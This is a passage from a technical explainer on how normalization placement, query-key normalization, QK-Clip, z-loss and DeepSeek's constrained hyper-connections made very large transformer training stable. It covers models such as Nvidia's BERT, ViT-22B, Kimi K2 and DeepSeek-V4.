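| 3.9 billion | 48 | 512 | 1.16 | 89.5% | 91.2 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model had the same dimensions as the one that had previously done worse than BERT-large, and it now did better. The largest model beat every published single model on RACE after only three quarters of its planned training.

The 3.9-billion-parameter model needed more than stable training, because it was too big for one GPU. A GPU has to hold the weights, the activations and the extra numbers that Adam stores for each parameter. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters fitted on one 32-gigabyte Nvidia GPU. For much larger models, Shoeybi and colleagues used model parallelism, which divides a single model among several GPUs.

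They arranged the division so that the GPUs would rarely have to wait for each other. A feedforward sublayer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. If each GPU holds some of the columns of $A$, it can apply the nonlinear function to its own part of the result, since

$$f\big(X[A_1, A_2]\big) = \big[f(XA_1),\, f(XA_2)\big]$$

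Each GPU then multiplies its part by the matching rows of $B$, and the GPUs add their results once at the end. Splitting $A$ by rows instead would require an exchange before the nonlinear function, because $f(u+v)$ is not $f(u) + f(v)$. Attention is even easier to split, because its heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) can run on different GPUs. A whole block needs only two exchanges on the forward pass and two on the backward pass.

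With this method, Nvidia also trained a GPT-2-style model with 72 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters, the largest left-to-right transformer its developers knew of at the time. Training on 512 GPUs achieved about three quarters of the ideal speed-up over a single GPU. The model kept GPT-2's pre-norm design, so model parallelism and hardware account for most of the increase from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters.

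To make the runs work, Shoeybi and colleagues also clipped the gradients, set smaller starting weights in the residual branches of deeper models, used 16-bit arithmetic where they could, and recomputed activations on the backward pass instead of storing them. They trained on 174 gigabytes of text and kept 10,000 steps of warmup for BERT, although Xiong and colleagues soon showed that pre-norm models could train without warmup.

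The 752-million-parameter model fit on one GPU, so a lack of memory did not cause its failure. Changing the order of operations fixed the problem at that size, but at 3.9 billion parameters Nvidia needed both the reordering and model parallelism. The evidence for the reordering is limited because Shoeybi and colleagues show the direct comparison only at 336 and 752 million parameters and do not repeat it with different random seeds.

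### What pre-norm costs

Pre-norm is stable because each later sublayer contributes a smaller share of the residual stream, but this also makes the later sublayers less useful. Training increases their share, though Liu and colleagues found that it stayed smaller than in post-norm models. When a sublayer hardly changes the stream, the next one receives nearly the same input, so the two could run in parallel with little difference, and extra depth behaves more like extra width.

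Post-norm models can outperform pre-norm models when they train successfully. Liu and colleagues compared the two placements under 15 combinations of settings. Pre-norm converged in all 15. Post-norm diverged in 7 but gave the better result in 7 of the other 8.

Gradients in pre-norm models can also be uneven in the opposite direction. *NormFormer* (2021) reports larger gradients in early layers than in late ones, whereas Xiong and colleagues had found them about equal at the start of training. NormFormer adds three normalization operations to each layer to even out the gradients. It reached a given perplexity sooner than well-tuned pre-norm models trained with the same compute.

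### The return of post-norm

Several designs try to give late layers more influence without losing stability. Liu and colleagues proposed Admin, an initialization scheme that limits each branch's share early in training and lets it grow later. They used it to train a 72-layer translation transformer.

DeepNorm keeps post-norm but strengthens the shortcut, so each sublayer computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

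and the branches start with smaller weights. LayerNorm cancels any change in overall scale, so only the ratio between shortcut and branch matters, and doubling one has the same effect on the output as halving the other. DeepNorm's developers used it to train a translation model with 1,000 layers. Trochelmann and colleagues accept that it works for very deep encoder-decoder models but found it less robust in decoder-only language models at high learning rates.

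Other designs leave the shortcut unnormalized but normalize each branch's output before adding it. This prevents a sublayer with large weights from dominating the residual stream, which plain pre-norm does not do. Swin Transformer V2, an image model with 3 billion parameters, normalizes only the branch's output, $x + \mathrm{LN}(F(x))$, while Peri-LN normalizes both its input and its output, $x + \mathrm{LN}(F(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$.

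Some developers mix placements within a model. Mix-LN uses post-norm in the early blocks and pre-norm in the later ones. HybridNorm uses post-norm for the feedforward sublayers and normalizes inside the attention sublayers.

KiteNorm is a recent attempt to restore post-norm throughout the model. Trochelmann and colleagues noticed that when a 12-block post-norm model failed at a high learning rate, its token vectors were aligning while their variance grew. The growing variance also shrinks the gradients. KiteNorm multiplies each branch by $1/(2L)$ in a model with $L$ blocks, which can reverse both the alignment and the variance growth early in training. It also normalizes each branch's input and uses one gain and one shift per LayerNorm instead of a separate pair for each activation.

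These changes didn't prevent the variance from growing again later, so KiteNorm adds a penalty to the loss, the average over all sublayers of

$$\max(0,\ \sigma^2 - 1)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vector entering LayerNorm after the addition. The penalty is zero while the variance stays below 1. A 96-block model without it diverged late in training, but the same model with the penalty did not.

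In the 48-block comparison, KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 19.1, compared with 20.2 for pre-norm with GPT-2's initialization and 19.8 for the best pre-norm variant. Trochelmann and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens. The table gives the models' final perplexity at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | KiteNorm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17.39 | 16.04 |
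| 0.0005 | 15.34 | 15.46 |
| 0.001 | 14.93 | 16.00 |
| 0.002 | 15.09 | 15.73 |
| 0.005 | 16.05 | diverged |

With each method at its best learning rate, KiteNorm was about 3% ahead of pre-norm. Pre-norm had loss spikes at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but finished training at four times its best rate, so it had some room for higher rates at this size. Trochelmann and colleagues tested no model above 1.3 billion parameters, a third of the size of Nvidia's 2019 BERT, so the result doesn't show that large models need KiteNorm. They also acknowledge that they chose their settings by tuning rather than from theory.

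Interest in post-norm keeps returning because it gives each new sublayer a larger share of the model's output, which helps the model use its depth but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. Pre-norm limits that sensitivity but makes less use of depth. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the alternative is a failed training run, but it wastes more money as developers train more late layers that contribute little. Trochelmann and colleagues write that pre-norm has largely replaced post-norm in large transformers, so not many developers have yet accepted the case for going back.

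### A stability fix in the service of size

Nvidia's BERT is the clearest example so far of a stability gain that developers turned into more parameters. Changing the order of operations fixed a larger model that had failed, and the paper reporting the fix also presented a model more than eleven times the size of BERT-large. Shoeybi and colleagues had set out to train bigger models and proposed even larger ones for future work. GPT-2 followed the earliest pre-norm models within about a year, but it is weaker evidence because nobody reported a failed post-norm version.

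Xiong and colleagues used pre-norm in models of ordinary size to remove warmup, cut the number of settings to tune and finish training sooner.

Developers had some alternatives to pre-norm. For small post-norm models, warmup or a low learning rate was usually enough, and Xiong and colleagues found that RAdam, a modified version of Adam, could replace warmup in their translation model. For larger BERT models, the researchers who first reported the decline in performance proposed ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in several layers. ALBERT scored 86.5% on RACE, slightly below Nvidia's 1.3-billion-parameter model, after training on three times as many tokens. Sharing weights saves memory but limits how much a model can learn. Two other methods followed, Admin in 2020 and DeepNorm later. Without pre-norm, developers would probably have found another way to train larger transformers within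 a year or two, but in 2019 pre-norm was the simplest solution and added almost no computation.

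## Growth of attention and output logits

Pre-norm keeps the input of every sublayer at a fixed scale. An attention sublayer multiplies that input by two weight matrices, and a standard transformer does not limit how large their product can grow. In 2023, researchers at Google found that this growth kept them from training image transformers with about 8 billion parameters. They fixed the problem with an extra normalization step and then trained a model with 22 billion.

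### From queries and keys to one-hot attention

For every token, each attention head computes a query, which represents what the token is looking for, and a key, which other tokens' queries are compared against. If $x_i$ is the normalized vector for token $i$, then $q_i = x_i W_Q$ and $k_j = x_j W_K$. The attention logit for token $i$ reading token $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

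where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Normalization limits the size of $x_i$ and $x_j$, so very large logits have to come from the weights. If training doubles how strongly both matrices stretch the relevant directions, the logit quadruples.

The softmax turns logits into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The table shows the weights for three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and with those logits multiplied by ten.

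| Token | Logit | Attention weight | Logit × 10 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 20 | 0.99995 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.000000002 |

With the larger logits, the weights are almost one-hot, so one token gets nearly all the attention. The head then learns very little, because changing the logits barely changes the weights. The derivative of A's weight $a$ with respect to its logit is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.22 with the smaller logits and 0.00005 with the larger ones. If the head has settled on the wrong token, gradient descent can hardly correct it.

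Growth can also reinforce itself. *QUEST* (2026) points out that the gradient reaching each token through attention is proportional to that token's attention weight. A token with a large key receives more attention and therefore more of the gradient, which can enlarge the matching queries too.

### ViT-22B

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats them as tokens. In early 2023, the largest one that used all its parameters for every image had 3.9 billion, far fewer than the largest language models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that models of around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. The models' attention logits had become extremely large and their attention weights almost one-hot.

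The team solved this by applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys before multiplying them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathrm{LN}(XW_Q)\,\mathrm{LN}(XW_K)^\top\right]$$

Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, applies LayerNorm to the queries and keys before their dot product. With a gain of 1, LayerNorm gives every query and key a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the size of each attention head, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. The 22-billion-parameter ViT-22B has 48 heads and a width of 6,144, so $d$ is 128 and the limit is about 11. Training can raise the limit by increasing the gains, but larger query and key projection weights alone no longer enlarge the logits.

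An 8-billion-parameter model diverged without QK-norm but trained normally with it. The next table compares ViT-22B with its two largest predecessors. To measure accuracy, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that differ from ImageNet's.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Layers | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
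| ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 1,664 | 48 | 88.98% | 69.55% |
| ViT-e | 3.9 billion | 1,792 | 56 | 89.26% | 71.54% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 6,144 | 48 | 89.51% | 74.30% |

ViT-22B had 5.5 times as many parameters as ViT-e but eight fewer layers, so its designers used the stability gain to make the model wider. They also needed a way to divide the model among many chips. Their method used 54.9% of the chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 44.0% for ViT-e.

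### Output logits and z-loss

If $y_i$ is the output logit for token $i$ in a language model's vocabulary, the final softmax gives that token a probability of

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop all the logits from drifting together. But near −100, the widely used 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent steps of 0.5, so smaller differences between logits disappear.

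The developers of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, countered this drift with z-loss, a penalty added to the training loss:

$$10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2$$

The penalty is zero when $Z = 1$, which makes the logits equal to the logarithms of the probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, $\log Z$ is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. If all three logits fall by 100, the probabilities stay the same but the penalty rises to 0.95, a large addition to a typical language-model loss of 2 or 3.

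### Reproducing the failures in small models

Few researchers can afford to let an 8-billion-parameter model fail repeatedly in order to study it. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that small language models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They trained models of different sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured how much the final loss depended on that choice:

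$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, and $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss at any of the rates. A model that trains equally well at every rate has a sensitivity of zero.

Without QK-norm, attention logits grew and training diverged at high learning rates, with larger models diverging at lower rates. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to learning rate still rose as models grew, and it rose faster with depth than with width. muP did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

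Wortsman and colleagues also reproduced the output-logit failure. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training. Without weight decay, this happened at every size they tested. Z-loss prevented it, and in the larger models so did weight decay.

Results from the small models also predicted how a larger one would fail. All the runs whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. Wortsman and colleagues plotted the largest logit at step 2,000 against model size and extended the curve, which predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model without QK-norm, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

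The second prediction concerned Adam, which divides the average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. Gradients shrank as models grew, and in the largest models they were approaching this constant. A gradient equal to the constant gets only half the intended update. Lowering the constant to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at the highest learning rate. Both predictions apply to slow divergence, since the team did not study sudden loss spikes.

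One-hot attention may not fully explain the instability. In one of their experiments, they replaced the softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, but the logits still grew and training still became unstable. They suspect the underlying problem is that logits depend on the product of two sets of growing weights.

Large attention logits can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. They occur in a few heads that send most of their attention to a single "sink" token, and further training changed the maximum by no more than 1%. Continued growth in logits is therefore a better warning sign than large size alone.

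### QK-Clip and Kimi K2

In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a method that limits attention logits without normalizing queries and keys. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The model, also called Kimi K2 (unrelated to K2-V2 and K2-Horizon), passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so about 32 billion parameters are active for any one token.

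Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in every direction. In its earlier experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same amount of text and computation than models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. But attention logits exploded more often with Muon. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. At that level, Moonshot's engineers usually saw loss spikes and sometimes divergence.

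Kimi K2 could not easily use QK-norm because it saves memory with multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys. The full keys therefore aren't available to normalize when the model generates text. Capping the logits just before the softmax was possible, but the products of queries and keys could still grow before the cap was applied.

Their method, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. At each training step it works as follows:

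1. The model processes a batch, and each head records its largest attention logit, $S_{\max}$.
2. Muon updates the weights as usual.
3. For each head with $S_{\max}$ above a threshold $\tau$, the program computes $\gamma = \tau / S_{\max}$.
4. It multiplies that head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each, so their product shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$.

Moonshot set $\tau$ to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and QK-Clip halves both matrices, which brings the logit back to about 100. In latent attention, all heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the head's query by the full $\gamma$.

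Bai and colleagues report that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Their published loss curve is unsmoothed but omits the very beginning of the run. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the attention heads at least once during the first 70,000 steps and on none after that. In a test on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters and a stricter threshold of 30, clipping hardly changed the loss.

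This is weaker evidence than the comparison with ViT models. *Kimi K2* presents no full-size run without QK-Clip, and the exploding logits in the 53-billion-parameter model don't by themselves show that the run failed. Later results are also mixed. *Musec* (2026) found that Muon with QK-Clip did better than plain Muon in a small model at a high learning rate, but the loss still oscillated throughout training.

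*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) supports Moonshot's choice of where to intervene. Its experiments used low-precision arithmetic to make training collapse, then compared remedies applied at the same point in training. Clipping the queries and keys brought the final loss down to 3.67 and 3.70 in two runs, while adjusting the scale inside the softmax left it at 6.45 and 8.07. A cap on the logits worked only when it also reduced the gradient flowing back to the queries and keys.

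### QK-norm in open models

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes QK-norm as a common component of modern language models and names OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. DeepSeek also uses a version of it, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which applies RMSNorm to each query head and to the compressed entries that serve as keys. This prevents exploding logits, and normalizing the compressed entries avoids the difficulty that Moonshot faced. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) also makes QK-norm work with latent attention and reports that, in a small model, this led to lower logits and fewer large gradient spikes than QK-Clip.

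OLMo 3 applies QK-norm to the queries of all heads in a layer together, and likewise to the keys. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that when this arrangement was combined with Muon, a few heads came to dominate and their logits kept growing. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. In Nvidia's model for tabular data, described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the learned gains in QK-norm kept growing, so the engineers removed them.

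Some of the many models that use QK-norm may not need it. Tao and colleagues trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with and without it. At 7 billion, the model with standard attention trained without trouble and had a validation loss of 2.89, compared with 2.90 for the one with QK-norm. Developers also use QK-norm and z-loss as an easy precaution in much smaller models. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, has both.

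QK-norm also has a drawback, because it removes most of the information in the lengths of queries and keys. A query's length controls how sharply its token's attention is focused, and a key's length controls how much attention its token receives from others. Tao and colleagues tested this in 190-million-parameter models by swapping key lengths between tokens. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.0001 with QK-norm, so the normalized model made almost no use of key length. Their alternative, QK-MAP, passes the input through sine and cosine functions, which keep the output's size fixed but still respond to changes in the input's magnitude. It had the lowest validation loss at all five model sizes they tested.

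### Falling stable rank as a rival explanation

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, trace training failures to a change in the shape of the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, measure how much it stretches different directions. Stable rank roughly counts how many directions matter:

$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

A matrix that stretches four directions by 1 has a stable rank of 4. If it instead stretches one direction by 1.9 and the other three by 0.36, its overall size stays the same, but its largest stretch nearly doubles and its stable rank falls to 1.1.

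Ren and colleagues watched a 24-layer model with 5 million parameters fail at an ordinary learning rate. Before the gradients exploded, the stable rank fell sharply and neighbouring layers began to stretch the same directions. They proved that if every one of $L$ layers has a largest stretch of at least $M$, and the alignment between neighbours is at least $a$ (where 1 is perfect), then the largest stretch of the whole network is at least

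$$\frac{(aM)^L}{a}$$

This is the exploding product from the simplest deep network again. If $aM$ is 1.5, the factor $(aM)^L$ is about 17,000 over 24 layers.

The MSign optimizer resets the stable rank every 100 steps by making all of a matrix's non-zero singular values equal while keeping its overall size. In tests on four models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters, training failed for all four with AdamW but not with MSign. MSign slowed training of the three larger models by 5% to 7%. In the two smallest models, applying MSign only to attention layers prevented failure, but applying it only to feedforward layers did not.

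The two explanations overlap, since a low stable rank in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ means a larger maximum stretch and so potentially larger logits. But falling stable rank can't easily explain Moonshot's problem. By a related measure, weights trained with Muon spread their stretching over more directions than weights trained with Adam, yet their logits explode more often. Attention weights can evidently go wrong in more than one way, and Ren and colleagues claim only that their mechanism is sufficient to cause failure. Their main experiments compare MSign with plain AdamW, not with QK-norm or QK-Clip.

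### Straight into larger models

ViT-22B is among the most direct examples of a stability technique being used to train a larger model. At 8 billion parameters, training failed without QK-norm and succeeded with it. The same paper introduced the 22-billion-parameter model, which was more than five times the size of the previous record holder. Wortsman's results suggest that a model of that size without QK-norm would have been even less stable than the 8-billion-parameter one at the same learning rate.

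In Kimi K2, QK-Clip mainly made Muon usable, and Moonshot used the gain to learn more from a limited supply of good text. K2 has 54% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, whose design it largely follows, but the same number of layers and 13% fewer active parameters. Kimi (2026) announced a successor, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and called it part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier". The announcement emphasizes other architectural changes, so K3 is better evidence of Moonshot's aims than of what QK-Clip made possible.

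Other developers used the same techniques for different purposes. *DriveZero* (2026), a self-driving system, used QK-Clip partly so that its vision model could run in 16-bit arithmetic with almost no loss of accuracy. The average error from the lower precision was 0.004 with QK-Clip and 0.032 with QK-norm.

Lowering the learning rate would probably have been the simplest substitute for QK-norm in the 8-billion-parameter vision model, but the model would have learned more slowly. Moonshot could have kept AdamW, but would have needed more text or computation to get the same result. More refined substitutes came later. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) sets the learning rates of the query and key weights so that logits can't change too quickly, and reports training about 10% faster than with QK-norm, though only in runs of 5,000 steps.

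The link to risk is less direct. ViT-22B classified images somewhat more accurately than its predecessor, with a larger gain on unfamiliar photographs, but this is no sign of greater danger. Kimi K2 is a stronger example of a link to risk because it can write software and use tools, and Moonshot released its weights for anyone to download. However, those abilities also depended on extensive training after the stable run, including reinforcement learning and practice with tools.

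## Multi-stream residual connections

QK-norm and QK-Clip act inside the attention sublayer. The path around each sublayer changed much less. In 2024, most language models still added a sublayer's output to its input, as the first residual networks had. That year, researchers at ByteDance split the residual stream into several parallel streams and let the network mix them. Their models reached a lower loss, but the mixing removed the direct path that had made residual networks stable. In December 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a way to restore that path, and about four months later it used the design in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

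### Hyper-connections

In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the tradeoff between post-norm, where gradients can vanish, and pre-norm, where the outputs of different layers become too alike.

Their design gives each token $n$ residual streams, typically four. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams entering sublayer $\ell$, the streams leaving it are

$$X_{\ell+1} = M_\ell X_\ell + b_\ell\, F_\ell\big(a_\ell^\top X_\ell\big)$$

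The read gates $a_\ell$ combine the streams into a single input for the sublayer, and the write gates $b_\ell$ set how much of its output each stream receives. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $M_\ell$ blends the streams with one another. The network learns all three and varies them from token to token. With one stream and all three fixed at 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary residual connection.

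In a model of width 2,560, four residual streams hold 10,240 numbers per token, but the attention and feedforward sublayers still process 2,560. The residual stream can therefore become much wider with almost no extra arithmetic.

An earlier version of the paper, *Hyper-Connections* (2024), tested the idea on a language model with about a billion parameters. Two streams lowered its loss from 2.811 to 2.792 and raised its average benchmark accuracy from 62.5% to 63.8%. Two older ways of widening the stream, Altup and ResiDual, helped early in training, but the models that used them ended up slightly behind the ordinary model.

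### Mixing breaks the clear path

In an ordinary residual network, later sublayers add to a signal but never multiply it. With hyper-connections, the streams that enter sublayer $\ell$ reach a later sublayer $L$ as

$$M_{L-1}\, M_{L-2} \cdots M_\ell\, X_\ell$$

plus whatever the sublayers in between have written. This is a product over layers again, like the one that makes plain deep networks hard to train.

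Suppose the entries of each mixing matrix are positive and every row adds up to 1.1. If all the streams hold the same value, each mixing step multiplies it by 1.1, and after 84 sublayers it has grown about 3,000-fold. If the rows add up to less than 1, the value shrinks. The gradient passes through the same matrices in reverse, so its growth depends on the column sums.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports DeepSeek's measurements of this growth in a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token, trained on 262 billion tokens. The model had 30 blocks, each with two sublayers. The researchers multiplied the mixing matrices together and recorded the largest row sum and column sum of the result, ignoring signs. This gain should be close to 1, but it peaked near 3,000. An average factor of only 1.14 per sublayer is enough to reach that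 value over 60 sublayers.

This model's loss jumped at around step 12,000 of 50,000, and its gradients became unstable at the same time. A comparison model with ordinary residual connections trained stably.

### Making rows and columns add up to one

DeepSeek could have removed the danger by fixing every mixing matrix to the identity, but the streams would then no longer mix. In early experiments, mixing seemed to be the most valuable part of the design. Adding mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for mixing and both sets of gates together.

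Xie and colleagues therefore kept the mixing but required each matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are never negative and every row and every column adds up to 1. They called the method manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. To obtain such a matrix, they used the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, published in 1967:

1. Take the exponential of every entry, which makes them all positive.
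2. Divide each column by its sum.
3. Divide each row by its sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run 20 times.

With two streams, suppose the network produces raw entries of 1.39, 0, 0 and 0. The table follows them through the algorithm.

| Stage | Top row | Bottom row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the exponential | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Columns divided | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 | 1, 1 |
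| Rows divided | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.90, 1.10 |
| After a second round | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.99, 1.01 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1, 1 |

Dividing the rows changes the column sums, but by less each time. The algorithm ends by dividing the rows, so any remaining error is in the column sums.

The final matrix turns streams holding 6 and 0 into streams holding 4 and 2, so the average is still 3. The average always stays the same because each column adds up to 1, which passes on each stream's whole value without adding to it. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the average of the streams therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network, so mHC still contains the clear path.

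A doubly stochastic matrix also can't lengthen a signal. Any such matrix is a weighted average of permutations, which only reorder the streams and so preserve length, and averaging vectors of equal length never gives a longer one. Its norm, the most it can stretch any signal, is therefore at most 1. The property survives multiplication too. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ add up to 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, then

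$$AB\,\mathbf{1} = A\,\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

and the same argument works for columns. A product of 60 exact doubly stochastic matrices is as safe as a single one.

mHC also limits the gates with a sigmoid $\sigma$, which gives values between 0 and 1. The read gates are $\sigma(z)$ and the write gates $2\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the network's raw output. Keeping the gates positive prevents contributions with opposite signs from cancelling.

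### Results at 27 billion parameters

With mHC, the largest gain across the 27-billion-parameter model fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. The gain stayed above 1 because 20 rounds of normalization leave a small error in the column sums. The loss no longer jumped, and it finished 0.021 below the ordinary model's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary residual connections | Unconstrained hyper-connections | mHC |
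|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | difficult reasoning | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | sensible endings | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | factual knowledge | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

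The unstable model still beat the ordinary one on all eight tests, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for mHC, so most of the improvement came from having several streams. At this size, a gain of 3,000 and a jump in the loss lowered the model's average score by about one point.

The extra streams also slow training. They add little arithmetic, but a GPU has to move the wider stream in and out of memory at every sublayer. With four streams, a simple implementation moves about 34 numbers for each unit of model width, compared with 3 for an ordinary residual connection. DeepSeek's engineers merged several operations into one, recomputed some activations instead of storing them, and overlapped communication between GPUs with other work. This kept the extra training time to 6.7%.

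Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mHC shrank only slightly as models grew. They mention larger internal training runs but give no details.

### DeepSeek-V4

Both models in the *DeepSeek-V4* series use mHC with four streams and 20 rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp. The next table compares them with their predecessor.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | SimpleQA score | MMLU-Pro score |
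|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | not compared | 28.3 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 30.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 55.2 | 73.5 |

SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The scores are for the base models, before DeepSeek trained them to follow instructions and use tools.

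V4-Pro has 61 blocks, about twice as many as the test model in "mHC", and about 60 times as many parameters. DeepSeek scaled the method up quickly, though the move probably took longer than four months, because the internal runs suggest that V4 was already in development when the mHC paper appeared.

DeepSeek changed much else at the same time, so comparing V4 with V3.2 can't show how much mHC contributed. V4's most striking gain is efficiency on long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored keys and values. This saving comes from a new attention mechanism that compresses the keys and values, and mHC slightly reduces it by widening the residual stream. DeepSeek credits the Muon optimizer with faster convergence, and the company also built a larger, more varied training set with more long documents.

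The jump in factual knowledge can't come from mHC either. Flash has the same connections as Pro and trained on almost as many tokens, but on SimpleQA it scored only 1.8 points above V3.2, while Pro scored 25 points above Flash. The main difference between Flash and Pro is size. Flash beat V3.2 on most tests with fewer than half the parameters, and mHC may have helped there, along with the new attention, optimizer and data.

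Nor did mHC make training trouble-free, since both models still had loss spikes, which DeepSeek linked to their expert layers.

### Where the constraint leaks

The doubly stochastic rule constrains what passes around a sublayer, but does not limit the size of what the sublayer writes back. This caused a problem in *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' 314-billion-parameter model, which has 53 blocks and uses a modified form of mHC. A write gate of $2\sigma(z)$ can approach 2, and gates above 1 repeatedly amplified the sublayers' outputs, so unusually large activations built up with depth.

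Motif's engineers replaced mHC's fixed multiplier of 2 with one that fell gradually from 2 to 1 during pretraining. A raw output of 0 gave a gate of 1 at the beginning and 0.5 at the end. The model started out like standard mHC, but by the end no gate could amplify its signal.

The constraint can also fail numerically. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) trained a 28-block model with about 0.75 billion parameters. After 20 rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp, some column sums reached 2.0 in single mixing matrices and 3.6 in the product of the matrices. The algorithm converges slowly when some entries are much larger than others, which may explain the difference from DeepSeek's 1.6. These gains are still far below 3,000, and the small model's gradients stayed stable.

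Several variants avoid the approximation by building matrices that are exactly doubly stochastic. mHC-lite learns a weight for every permutation of the streams, which means 24 weights for four streams and 5,040 for seven. Liu and colleagues found that with seven streams this added about 2 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the base model. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) gives an exact construction that needs only $(n-1)^2$ free parameters for $n$ streams, or 9 for four streams.

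### Does constrained mixing do anything?

A more basic objection is that repeated averaging makes the streams alike, and a model gains little from four copies of the same stream. In the worked example, mixing turned streams of 6 and 0 into 4 and 2, so the difference between them fell from 6 to 2. Another step would reduce it to 2/3.

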